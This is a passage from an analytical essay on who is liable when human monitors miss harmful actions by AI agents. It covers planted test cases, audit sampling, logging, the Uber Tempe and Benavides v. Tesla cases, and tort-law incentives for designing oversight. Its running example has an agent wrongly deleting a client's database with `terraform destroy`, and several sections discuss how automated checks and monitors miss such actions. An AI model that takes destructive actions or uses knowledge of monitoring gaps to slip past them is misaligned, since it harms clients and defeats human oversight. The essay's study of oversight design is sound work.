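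Rankings of monitors by test score are particularly unreliable. If six monitors all had a true catch rate of 60% and each took 50 tests, the best and worst scores would typically differ by about 18 percentage points by chance. In that case, a manager who dismissed the lowest scorer every quarter would be punishing people at random. A court should also be careful about relying on one monitor's score.

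Buser and colleagues measured this problem as reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. It depends on the number of tests. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

kr ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r]

Their screeners needed an average of 125 tests each to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. They needed 214 to reach 0.8, the recommended minimum when a score has consequences for the person, and 481 to reach 0.9. At two tests a day, one monitor would take about 107 working days to reach 214 tests and more than a year to reach 481. Monitors may need fewer tests if their catch rates vary more than those of trained screeners. If monitors' true catch rates had a standard deviation of ten percentage points around a mean of 60%, about 100 tests each would give a reliability of 0.8.

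Easy tests make it harder to measure differences in people's skill. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, could not reliably rank 333 cabin-baggage screeners even after seven months, apparently because nearly all scored well. A harder set of images for hold baggage distinguished among 74 other screeners reasonably well after one month. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images once the average score approaches 90%.

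The company also needs to track wrong refusals alongside the catch rate, since a monitor who refuses everything passes every test. Hofer and Schwaninger's cabin screeners raised alarms on 0% to 19% of the bags where the software had inserted nothing, depending on the screener. Refusals are few enough that the company can have a second person check all of them.

### How tests change the work

Planted test cases make harm look more common than it is. In the example, harmful actions are 0.9% of the monitors' queue, but with 12 tests a day, actions that look harmful are 3.6%. This may help by reducing the rare-target effect. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which targets appeared in either 2% or 50% of images, and reports that people also look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare.

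In the signal detection model used earlier, the extra tests would lower the best criterion from 116 to 27 and raise the catch rate from 4% to 18% for a monitor with a sensitivity of 1.8 who considers all mistakes equally bad. Nobody has tested this on monitors of agents, and the change from 0.9% to 3.6% is much smaller than the one in the experiments. But if tests do keep people alert, the measured catch rate applies only while the tests continue, so a company that tests for one week a year shouldn't assume the result holds for the rest of the year.

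Monitors may also learn to recognise the tests. Scores at the airport rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had become familiar with the images, even though the airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. A deployer can check for familiarity by mixing old cases with new ones and comparing the results. If monitors catch 85% of the old cases and 60% of the new ones, 60% is the figure to use.

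Buser and colleagues warn that when the software indicates that an item was not a test, a screener may assume the bag is safe. Monitors could make a similar mistake by assuming every strange command is a test and refusing it without reporting it. They should therefore follow the same procedure for a suspicious action whether or not they think it is a test.

Airports still need covert tests because projected images do not test bag searches or pat-downs. A deployer can do the equivalent by having a test agent attempt something harmful in an isolated copy of the deployer's systems. This shows whether the automated check flags the action, whether the monitor refuses it, and whether the refusal stops the agent.

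### Auditing actions that nobody reviewed

Planted test cases in the monitors' queue provide no information about the 39,600 or so actions a day that the check lets through. A company can easily overlook these actions because its statistics come from what it caught. Facebook (2021) reported that, of the hate speech it removed, its systems had found over 97% before any user complained, up from 23.6% when it began publishing the figure. The company acknowledged that this figure did not show what it was missing. To find that out, it measures how much of the content people see breaks its rules.

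American litigants use random samples for the same purpose, to find out what a company missed when it searched its emails for evidence to hand over. In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), the plaintiffs asked for a random sample of the "null set", the documents the search had left out. The share of those documents that is relevant is called elusion. Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* reports that the court found the test reasonable and proportionate. The defendants had complained about the expense but offered no evidence of it, according to the National Law Review. The ruling concerned the disclosure of documents, not negligence, but a deployer that says auditing would have cost too much should still expect to be asked for figures.

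A later case, O2COOL v. Deal Genius, shows how imprecise such samples can be. According to FindLaw, the null set contained 590,706 documents, and a sample of 2,397 turned up two that the search had missed. Scaling up gives about 490 missed documents, but the 95% interval runs from about 60 to 1,800.

Harmful actions are much rarer than that, and most audits will find none. If the share of harmful actions is p, the chance that n random audits all find nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if n audits find nothing, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n.

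To show that fewer than 1 in 100,000 unflagged actions are harmful, the company would need to audit 300,000 of them and find none harmful. At three minutes each, the audits would occupy all six monitors for 500 working days. The auditors would probably find some harmful actions, too. A rate of 0.4 harmful actions among 39,600 is almost exactly 1 in 100,000, so they should expect to find about three.

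A more realistic programme of 20 audits a day would reach 4,400 in a year. If all were clean, the company could rule out a harm rate above about 1 in 1,500. That limit would still allow up to 27 missed harmful actions a day, when the example assumes only four in total. The year's audits would have about a 4% chance of finding even one of the harmful actions the check actually misses.

The audits would be much better at finding common failures. If a software update caused 1 in 1,000 unflagged actions to go wrong, a year of audits would almost certainly include an example, and a failure rate of 1 in 100 would usually show up within a few weeks. The sample should include actions that bypass the check, such as file edits.

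Elusion can also be misleading by itself. In the example, the check misses a tenth of all harmful actions even though its elusion rate is only 1 in 100,000. It is more useful to compare the estimated number of harmful actions missed with the number flagged.

Auditors make mistakes too. If they recognise only 60% of harmful actions, the company needs 500,000 clean audits instead of 300,000, so it should also plant test cases among the audits to measure how many they recognise. Audits also don't count as human review of the actions they skip. Draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) rejects ad hoc spot-checking as meaningful human involvement in significant decisions about people, because some decisions are never checked.

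### Sampling by severity

The company can learn more from the same 20 audits a day by choosing which actions to audit. Suppose that 100 of the unflagged actions each day could cause a loss above $50,000, because they change access rights or touch a live database. If all 20 daily audits came from this group and found no harmful actions in a year, the company could conclude that the group contained fewer than about 15 that year. With random audits, the same result would only rule out a rate of more than 27 harmful actions a day.

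When the possible losses are this uneven, most of the effort should go to the severe group. The company might also audit actions that scored just below the threshold, since most of the harmful actions that a reasonably good check misses would be there. It should record each action's chance of being chosen so that it can still estimate totals. If auditors check one in five actions in a group, each harmful action they find there counts as five.

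A few audits should remain completely random, because the company may have misjudged which actions are dangerous. A command such as `python3 setup.py` would not appear on a list of severe actions, but the script it runs could do harm.

### Records a court can use

Other regulated work already has rules about such records. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard; Cytotechnologist responsibilities* (2010), technicians who screen cervical smears must document each result, the hours they spent examining slides in each 24-hour period, and the number of slides, including those they examined for other employers. The ICO asks organisations to log each time a reviewer overrides an AI decision, with the reasons. A deployer of agents should keep:

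- the screen as the monitor saw it, anything else they opened, and the times
- each decision, with a short reason for refusals and for approving high-stakes actions
- each monitor's hours, breaks and number of reviews, and the length of the queue at the time
- the threshold, written rules and software versions in force, and why the deployer chose that threshold
- every planted test case, who wrote it, who saw it and what they decided
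- the sampling plan and results of every audit, including the clean ones

The reasons for approvals are easy to forget, but they matter most after a miss. A note such as "Listed the resources, all duplicates" takes five seconds to type. The test cases matter too, because a 95% catch rate means little if the tests were easy, and a deployer that expects a lawsuit has a motive to write easy ones.

Some of this material may belong to the developer. Passi and Singh advise deployers to adopt an agent only on terms that guarantee access to incident logs, set retention periods and give a right to independent assessment, instead of relying on the vendor's goodwill afterwards. The deployer should keep its logs for as long as a claimant can sue, not just for the AI Act's six-month minimum. The records will sometimes hurt the deployer, so whether it keeps them depends partly on what legal benefit it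 gets in return.

Suppose the hosting firm's client sues over its deleted database. The firm's records show that monitors caught 24 of 30 planted deletions of the same kind when they had ten minutes for each, but only 9 of 30 when they had two. A careful review would probably have saved the database if the monitor had ten minutes that night, but probably not if the monitor had two. With only two minutes, the client has a stronger argument that the workload was too heavy than that the monitor was inattentive.

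## Who answers for a missed harmful action

When a monitor misses a harmful action, the victim can blame the monitor, the deployer that employs the monitor, or the developer of the software. No court appears to have ruled on such a claim about software agents. The two closest cases involve people who took their eyes off the road while software was driving. One ended with a criminal conviction for the person in the driver's seat, and the other with a $243 million judgment against the manufacturer.

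### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and the software and take over in an emergency, much like a monitor who watches an AI agent live.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), says the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. It determined that a crash was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid one. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard in such emergencies, to prevent erratic braking, and relied on the operator to respond. Yet the system was "not designed to alert the operator",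 according to the board's preliminary report, quoted in Fortune (2018).

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Video from inside the car shows her looking down for nearly a third of the journey, including about five of the last six seconds. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The car left a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and from then on Herzberg was where such an operator would normally look. Stopping took about 2.1 seconds, which left just under two seconds to notice her and start braking. An operator who spotted her as early as the software did would have had 3.5 seconds to start braking.

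It also found serious faults in Uber's supervision. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two operators to one, which let it run more cars. Uber had also turned off the Volvo's own emergency braking during self-driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. A camera filmed every operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, even though Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in less than a year. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and nobody had ever reprimanded her.

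The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor as the probable cause and listed Uber's failures as contributing factors. Visual Expert, a website about human perception, criticises the board for blaming her. Whether the board calls a failure the probable cause or a contributing factor has little direct legal effect, because the NTSB does not assign fault and federal law bars its reports from evidence in damages claims.

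A county attorney cleared Uber of criminal liability in 2019 (Fortune, 2019), but prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. The charge could have brought eight years in prison, according to newmobility.news' *Driver convicted for deadly accident in Uber’s self-driving car* (2023). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

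LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that the prosecutor told the court Vasquez, the backup driver, had "one job and one job only". Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a second phone while a show played on her own. They also argued that a crash was bound to happen eventually once Uber put her in the car alone.

The conviction is a poor guide to the standard of care. The offence she admitted involves recklessness, which is more serious than negligence, and because she pleaded guilty, the court did not have to explain what a careful operator would have done. There was no civil ruling either, because Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks. Fortune noted that the settlement avoided a possible precedent on liability.

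### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which helps with steering and speed but requires the driver's constant attention. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

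Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom dismissed their claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation but let the rest go to trial. The remaining claims, about the car's design and Tesla's warnings, were product liability claims, so the plaintiffs had to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that Tesla had been careless.

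The plaintiffs alleged that the car's design was defective because it let McGee use Autopilot on a road it was not suited to, did too little to make him pay attention, and did not brake for a vehicle parked off the road. They also argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do, which encouraged drivers to stop watching. According to the legal study site Quimbee, Autopilot detected the parked car, one of the two people beside it and the stop sign, but neither warned McGee nor braked.

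In August 2025 the jury found that both the defect and McGee's negligence were legal causes of the harm, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Compensatory damages came to about $129 million, and Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. In February 2026 Bloom upheld the verdict and wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal.

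### The arguments on appeal

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the case page of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla.

Tesla mainly argues that McGee alone caused the crash. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) pointed out that he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and that he admitted he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. It said he had neither read nor followed its warnings, and that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. It also objected that the jury had heard prejudicial evidence about Elon Musk's predictions, other accidents and Tesla's handling of crash data.

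The other side answers that McGee was inattentive partly because of the product. Electrek, a news site critical of Tesla, reports in *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* that he believed Autopilot would prevent a crash and so thought he could use his phone. It also reports that Bloom sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations, after a researcher recovered crash data that the company had said did not exist.

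Tesla's causation argument seems strongest against the claim about braking, because McGee was pressing the accelerator. It is weaker against the claim about driver monitoring, because a system that had warned McGee earlier, or had refused to operate on that road, might have changed his behaviour before he dropped the phone. Tesla replies that the plaintiffs' experts only speculated about this.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) sets out two tests for a design defect under Florida law. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than ordinary buyers would expect when used as intended or in another way the maker could reasonably foresee. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product unsafe. The Chamber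 argues that the missing features were not customary in 2019 and that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused more false alarms. But the Florida statute it cites refers to the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A feature can be technically feasible before any competitor sells it, so the lack of a better car in 2019 supports Tesla's case but does not settle whether the design was defective.

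The punitive damages are probably the most vulnerable part of the judgment. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argues that Florida reserves them for conduct comparable to manslaughter, and that a state appeals court rejected them in 2025 in a similar Autopilot case, Tesla v. Banner. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want them at least capped at three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, which would reduce the total from $243 million to about $170 million. Tesla also argues that the Constitution limits them to an amount equal to its share, which would reduce the total to about $85 million.

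### Dividing the loss

Comparative fault lets a jury divide responsibility by percentage, as the jury did between McGee and Tesla. A jury can also assign part of the fault to the victim, which reduces the victim's damages. In some places each defendant pays only its own share. In others the victim can collect the whole award from any one defendant, which then has to recover the other defendants' shares from them.

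If McGee had been working for Tesla at the time, Tesla would also have had to answer for his 67% share of the fault in Benavides. Employers are liable for their employees' negligence on the job even when the employers did nothing wrong, a rule called vicarious liability. An employee who approves commands without reading them is usually still doing the job, though badly, so the employer would remain liable.

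Suppose a client of the hosting firm loses a database worth $50,000. A jury puts 50% of the fault on the monitor, 30% on the firm for having no second check on deletions, and 20% on the client for keeping no backup. If the monitor is the firm's employee, the firm owes 80%, or $40,000. If the monitor works for an outside contractor and each defendant pays only its own share, the firm owes $15,000 and the contractor $25,000. The client may never recover that $25,000 if the contractor has no money or insurance.

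The firm's 30% is for its own negligence, which a court judges separately from the monitor's. A deployer can be negligent in hiring, training, staffing or supervision, in setting the threshold, or in giving an agent access it did not need. Outsourcing the monitoring does not remove this liability, because the deployer still makes many of those choices.

The developer's liability depends on whether its product was defective. An approval screen that hides what a command will delete might fail Florida's second test, since listing the items to be deleted would be an inexpensive alternative design. But a client whose losses are purely financial may still have to rely on its contract.

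A company that is sued may also argue that the monitor's carelessness broke the chain of legal causation between the company's conduct and the harm. Tesla made essentially this argument about McGee. The argument generally fails when that carelessness is what made the company's conduct risky. Uber, for example, knew that its operators used their phones, and the NTSB concluded that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. Similarly, a developer that knows its users approve 97% of prompts can hardly claim that it was unforeseeable that one of them would approve something without reading it.

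However, even if a company expects some of its monitors to stop paying attention, that does not excuse those who do, and the company can still be right to call their inattention negligent.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how blame for an automated system's failure falls on the nearest human operator, even though the operator had little control over what happened. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it.

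The criminal proceedings in Tempe fit this description. Uber chose to rely on one person to notice what its software missed, and prosecutors convicted only that person. The public could also watch video of her failure, but there was no footage of Uber's failures, which were decisions about crews and braking.

On any plausible standard, a person whose job is to watch the road is at fault if she stops watching it. Vasquez's inattention was more than a momentary lapse at the end of a long shift. She was less than two and a half hours into her shift and had spent only about 45 minutes of it driving. Earlier in the trip, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. The NTSB called this "a clear example of deliberate engagement in visual distraction".

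I think the reply is right about Vasquez but does not answer Elish's complaint about the companies. The board also described the distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. An operator can choose to look at her phone even when the company has created conditions in which many operators will do the same. Her fault would reduce Uber's share of the damages, but it would not make it reasonable for Uber to leave the recordings unwatched.

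Benavides shows that a jury can blame both parties. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) interprets the verdict as a warning that Tesla's strategy of blaming the driver may not work with juries. But the jury still assigned twice as much responsibility to McGee as to Tesla.

Whether a monitor who misses an agent's harmful action is at fault, or is a crumple zone who takes the blame for the system's failure, depends on whether they could have done the job properly. Someone who approves a command unread is much more at fault if they had ten minutes, a readable screen and the power to refuse than if they had thirty seconds and a cryptic log.

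### Jurors and ignored warnings

Experiments on medical malpractice suggest that jurors will judge a monitor harshly for approving something that software had flagged. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked American adults to judge a fictional radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had detected the abnormality than if the system had missed it too. They tended to be more lenient when told how often the system raised false alarms.

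This matters a great deal for monitors who review a queue, because software has flagged every action they see. Whenever they miss a harmful one, the claimant can say they ignored a warning. Their best answer is the record of false alarms. In the running example, about one flagged action in 117 is harmful, so the warning that looks clear in court was one of more than a hundred that looked much the same at the time.

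The size of the effect may differ in real trials, because the participants read short written cases, while real jurors hear witnesses and deliberate together. A radiology system may also mark a specific spot on a scan, and overlooking a marked spot is harder to excuse than overlooking a problem flagged only by a risk score. If a deployer's check gives monitors a clear reason for each flag, they will catch more harmful actions, but their misses will be harder to defend.

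### Three versions of the hosting firm's case

To prove causation, the client whose database the hosting firm's agent deleted with `terraform destroy` normally has to show that proper care would more likely than not have saved the database. In the firm's own tests, monitors caught 80% of planted deletions when they had ten minutes for each and 30% when they had two. There were only 30 tests at each speed, but the 95% interval is entirely above one half at ten minutes (63% to 90%) and entirely below it at two (17% to 48%).

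The table shows how the client's chances depend on which precaution the client says was missing. It assumes that a better automated check would have flagged 60% of such commands.

| What happened | Precaution the client says was missing | Chance it would have saved the database |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor had ten minutes but was inattentive | A careful ten-minute review | 80% |
| Monitor was overloaded and had two minutes | A careful two-minute review | 30% |
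| Monitor was overloaded and had two minutes | Enough staff for a ten-minute review | 80% |
| The check never flagged the command | A better check, then a ten-minute review | 48% |
| The check never flagged the command | A rule flagging every `terraform destroy`, then a ten-minute review | 80% |

#### Inattentive within the limit

A monitor with a light queue and ten minutes to spare approves a command after four seconds, without opening the list of what it will delete. This is the easiest case for the client to win, because the monitor skipped a fixed step, which courts seldom excuse, and a careful review would probably have caught the danger. The firm is vicariously liable.

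The firm's own conduct is also open to question if its logs contain months of four-second approvals that no manager reviewed, which would closely resemble Uber's unwatched recordings. A separate finding against the firm doesn't change what it owes if it employs the monitor, but could matter a lot if a contractor employs the monitor. The finding also matters to the monitor, whose job and reputation may depend on who is blamed.

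#### Overloaded

The monitor now has two minutes because the firm has doubled the number of agents without hiring anyone. A claim that the monitor was careless will probably fail because the catch rate is only 30%, so the client does better to sue over the staffing. The client would have to show that more monitors were worth their cost under the Hand formula, and that a ten-minute review would probably have saved the database.

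The firm could reply that extra time would have changed nothing, because this monitor approves everything in four seconds even on quiet days. But careful review would also have failed for lack of time, so neither failure made the difference on its own. It would be strange if the client recovered nothing because there were two failures instead of one. Courts can avoid that result by treating each failure as a cause when either would have been sufficient. The firm's argument is especially unattractive coming from an employer, since it answers for both its staffing and its employee.

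#### Never flagged

Here the monitor did nothing wrong, because the command never reached them. Vasquez's software gave her no useful warning either, but she could have seen Herzberg through the windscreen. A monitor who works from a queue cannot see the actions that the check lets through, so blaming them for one would be a clear case of the moral crumple zone.

The client has to challenge the firm's threshold, its choice of check, or the check's design. If the complaint is that the threshold was too high, the client should be able to tell from the log whether a lower one would have flagged the command. A command that scored 62, for example, would have been missed at a threshold of 70 and flagged at 60. But the firm can reply that a lower threshold would have produced more false alarms than the monitors could review, so the client may also have to prove that the firm should have hired more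 people.

If the client argues that the firm should have bought a better check, it must prove that the check would have flagged the command and that the monitor would then have caught it. With a 60% chance of the first and an 80% chance of the second, the chance of both is 48%, so the client could lose even though each step was more likely than not. Some American courts compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery, but a client could not count on them to extend that rule to a database.

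The client's best argument is that the firm should have had a simple rule sending every `terraform destroy` to a monitor. The rule would certainly have flagged the command, so the chance of catching it would have been the monitor's 80%. It would also have put very little burden on the firm. Claude Code's automatic mode blocks the same command by default, which is good evidence that the rule was feasible. The client could make much the same argument against the developer of the check, claiming that a reasonable alternative design was available.

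## How liability rules change the way oversight is designed

Deployers that expect lawsuits will design their oversight with liability in mind. For instance, if courts make a company pay for mistakes made by its human monitors but not for those made by its software, the company has a reason to rely on software. One way to compare liability rules is to imagine a deployer that cares only about its own costs and work out what oversight it would build under each rule.

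### Paying for every human lapse

Cooter and Porat use a numerical example to show how liability for lapses can lead to worse precautions. An activity causes 500 of harm if nobody takes precautions, and the injurer can choose between precautions A and B. The injurer's lapses cause all the harm that remains after A. The harm that remains after B has natural causes, so the injurer does not have to pay for it. The last column also assumes that taking no precaution would be negligent.

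| | Cost of precaution | Remaining harm | Total cost to society | Cost to the injurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No precaution | 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Precaution A | 100 | 300 | 400 | 400 |
| Precaution B | 120 | 350 | 470 | 120 |

B costs more than A and prevents less harm, but the injurer will choose it because it leaves the victims to bear the remaining 350.

Cooter and Porat apply this to a city choosing between a police officer and a traffic light at a junction. The officer may keep traffic moving better but will sometimes lapse. When the light fails, the city can argue that it used the best available technology, so it has a reason to install the light even where an officer would do more good.

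The company in the running example has a similar choice. Suppose the average harmful action costs $5,000. The company's six monitors cost $2,400 a day and miss 1.44 harmful actions a day, and the check lets through another 0.4. The harm comes to $9,200 a day, for a total cost of $11,600. Suppose the company could instead have software allow or block every action for $600 a day. Ignoring the cost of wrongly blocked actions, the software would be better for society if it stopped more than 45% of harmful actions.

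But if a company pays for every harmful action its monitors miss and for none that its software misses, monitors cost it $9,600 a day and software costs it $600. The company will choose the software even if the software stops only 20% of harmful actions, which would cost society an extra $5,000 a day.

Claude Code's automated check did better than 45% in some tests and worse in others, depending mainly on how easy the harmful actions were to recognise. Replacing human monitors with software is therefore likely to help with plainly dangerous commands, which people approving long runs of prompts rarely catch. It is more likely to do harm where a person has information the software lacks, such as which of a colleague's files are still in use.

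A company that keeps its monitors has some reason to hire more, because each lapse costs it money. It also has a reason to raise the threshold, because it pays nothing for a harmful action that the check lets through, but has a 40% chance of having to pay for one that reaches a monitor. It can speed up its agents cheaply if software handles the extra actions. It gains nothing in court from recording its monitors' breaks or training.

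Liability could also make written procedures worse. Because courts forgive errors of judgment more readily than errors of execution, Cooter and Porat expect a hospital to prefer a treatment that involves difficult choices over one that is difficult to perform, even if the first is more dangerous. A deployer might likewise stop requiring monitors to list what a deletion will remove and tell them to use their judgment instead. A claimant could not then point to a skipped step, but the monitors would catch fewer bad deletions.

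In practice, a deployer can be liable for negligently choosing software, and a developer can be liable for a defective design, as the jury found in Benavides v. Tesla. Developers also have a reason to keep a person involved. *Explainability matters* (2025), on AI in healthcare, points out that manufacturers' liability is narrower when a human user is always in control and grows with automation. A developer might therefore keep an approval prompt that prevents little harm, because the prompt shifts the blame to whoever clicks it.

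*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that the person who approves an agent's last step is exposed to liability, while the designer of the memory component that caused the error is not. This leaves some parties, such as the designer, with too little reason to be careful.

### A defence for careful preparation

Cooter and Porat propose that a defendant who lapsed should escape liability by proving reasonable preparatory care, such as rest, training and limits on load. If x₁ is the care taken at the critical moment, x₂ is the preparatory care, and the asterisks mark what the law requires of each, the defendant is not liable when

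x₁ < x₁* and x₂ ≥ x₂*

In the example, an injurer who takes precaution A now pays only 100, compared with 120 for B, and so chooses A. Proving preparatory care also has a cost, k, and with these numbers the defence works only if k is less than 20.

Defendants have to prove that they took preparatory care because they control the evidence. American product law once put this burden on the victim. Someone hurt by a cracked soft drink bottle usually had to show that the manufacturer's quality control was poor, but seldom could. Courts later began to infer negligence from some accidents unless the manufacturer proved that its quality control was reasonable. Most states eventually made manufacturers liable for such defects no matter how good their quality control was.

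The defence would make a load cap, planted test cases and complete logs valuable to a deployer in court. Twelve tests a day take about $48 worth of the monitors' time, and the misses the tests might help to excuse cost $7,200 a day. To keep the monitors within the cap, the deployer would also have to keep its threshold high enough and hire more monitors before running more agents.

The monitor might also use the defence, though it would not cover deliberate neglect. Cooter and Porat leave open whether a doctor who lapsed from fatigue should be able to cite the hours the hospital demanded, but say that if the doctor can, a negligent hospital must be liable. Without that condition, an exhausted monitor and the deployer that overworked them could both escape liability.

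The defence can fail when the better precaution costs the injurer more. The original numbers don't show this because A is both better and cheaper. If A cost 130, it would still be better for society, with a total cost of 430 against 470 for B, but the injurer would pay 130 for A or 120 for B and would choose B again. The company in the running example has the same incentive, since monitors cost $2,400 a day and software costs $600. The defence alone would not stop it from replacing the monitors with bad software. A court would have to find that choice unreasonable, and Cooter and Porat acknowledge that this takes a lot of information about the precautions the company did not take.

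The defence also hurts the company's clients. If it always succeeded, they would lose about $1.6 million over 220 working days from the monitors' misses, and the company could add agents without paying for the extra misses. For this reason, Cooter and Porat would allow the defence for activities such as medicine, which partly benefit people who do not pay for them, but not for driving. Using agents to cut a company's own costs at its clients' risk seems more like driving than medicine.

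Some deployers would comply only on paper, by writing easy test cases or setting a cap that nobody enforces. Others might keep good test results and discard the bad ones, so a court should insist on seeing the whole series.

A deployer may escape liability under ordinary causation rules even when its preparation was clearly poor. Suppose poor preparation raises the chance of a lapse that causes an accident from 3% to 4%. Only one in four such accidents is then due to the poor preparation, so a victim cannot show that it probably caused the accident. Cooter and Porat suggest presuming causation, awarding the victim 25% of the loss, or charging a repeat defendant for its excess harm. Under the third approach, if overload cut the six monitors' catch rate from 60% to 40%, their misses would rise from 317 a year to 475, and the company would pay for the extra 158.

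### Strict liability

Under strict liability, the deployer pays for every harmful action its agents take. In Cooter and Porat's example, the injurer bears the full cost to society and chooses A, even if A costs 130. The company in the running example would replace its monitors only if the software stopped more than 45% of harmful actions. It would have no reason to raise the threshold to keep harmful actions away from monitors, since it would pay for the harm either way. It would hire a seventh monitor if that prevented more than $400 of harm a day, and no court would have to estimate the figure.

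Strict liability also gives the deployer a reason to limit how much its agents do. The $9,200 of daily harm averages 23 cents for each of the 40,000 actions, so the company would stop using agents for typical actions worth less than that. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a much longer route because it is prettier. A negligence court would rarely ask whether the view was worth the added danger to pedestrians, but under strict liability the driver would have to pay for any harm that resulted.

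Ramakrishnan nevertheless prefers negligence for the companies that develop AI models. Gabriel Weil argues that negligence law cannot reach the decision to take on a dangerous activity. Ramakrishnan disagrees because courts can find it negligent to release a product at all if the remaining risk is too great. This is a good answer for a dangerous new model, but it is less convincing for a deployer that goes from 50 agents to 60, because courts are unlikely to examine that decision.

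He also argues that strict liability works badly when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for. He compares three safety programmes for a hypothetical developer with $5 billion in assets that might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The last two columns of the table add expected costs calculated from his figures.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected cost to the developer | Expected cost to society |
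|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability the developer chooses the basic programme because it can lose at most $5 billion. Ramakrishnan says that a negligence rule gives it a significant incentive to do more, since a careful developer can escape liability. His figures support this only in part. The developer would pay $50 million for the advanced programme if courts required it, to avoid an expected $60 million, but if courts required the comprehensive programme, it would do better to spend $10 million on the basic one and risk bankruptcy. *Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) proposes strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for some uses, which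 would at least provide money for victims of an insolvent company.

Strict liability has a mixed effect on the role of logs. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that it serves victims better when evidence of how a person and an AI system interacted is unavailable. The hosting firm's client, for example, would not have to prove that the monitor was inattentive. But a claimant still has to prove that an agent caused the loss, and a log may be the only proof. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that lets anyone download and run its model, and so has no record of how people use it. If someone uses the model for a cyberattack, the victims may be unable to show which model was involved. Choosing this riskier form of release could count against the developer under negligence, but not under strict liability.

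If strict liability fell on the developer instead of the deployer, the developer would have more reason to improve its prompts and make its checks more cautious by default, but the deployer would have less reason to hire monitors. Making both liable avoids this if the law or their contract divides the cost.

### Changing what the defendant has to prove

Two other proposals keep negligence but make it easier to prove. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, objects that current rules require a human overseer without asking whether that person can do the job. Htin, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, would impose three duties:

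- Deployers must design the overseer's job around what people can do, and train them for failures.
- Developers must show that their systems are technically robust.
- Both must watch for failures after release and report them.

One recommended technique is to slow people down on purpose, for instance by having judges write down their reasoning before seeing a defendant's risk score. Monitors could record their own view of an action before seeing the agent's explanation. If this added a minute to each of the 420 daily reviews, the six monitors would be busy 93% of the time instead of 70%, and the company would need two more monitors to return to 70%. It could also slow its agents or raise the threshold for review.

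Htin would presume that a developer was negligent when its system causes harm that nobody can explain. The developer could rebut the presumption by showing that it had followed a recognised process, such as the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Following any widely recognised standard would be initial evidence of reasonable care, an arrangement known as a safe harbour. Texas's AI statute already gives developers this kind of protection.

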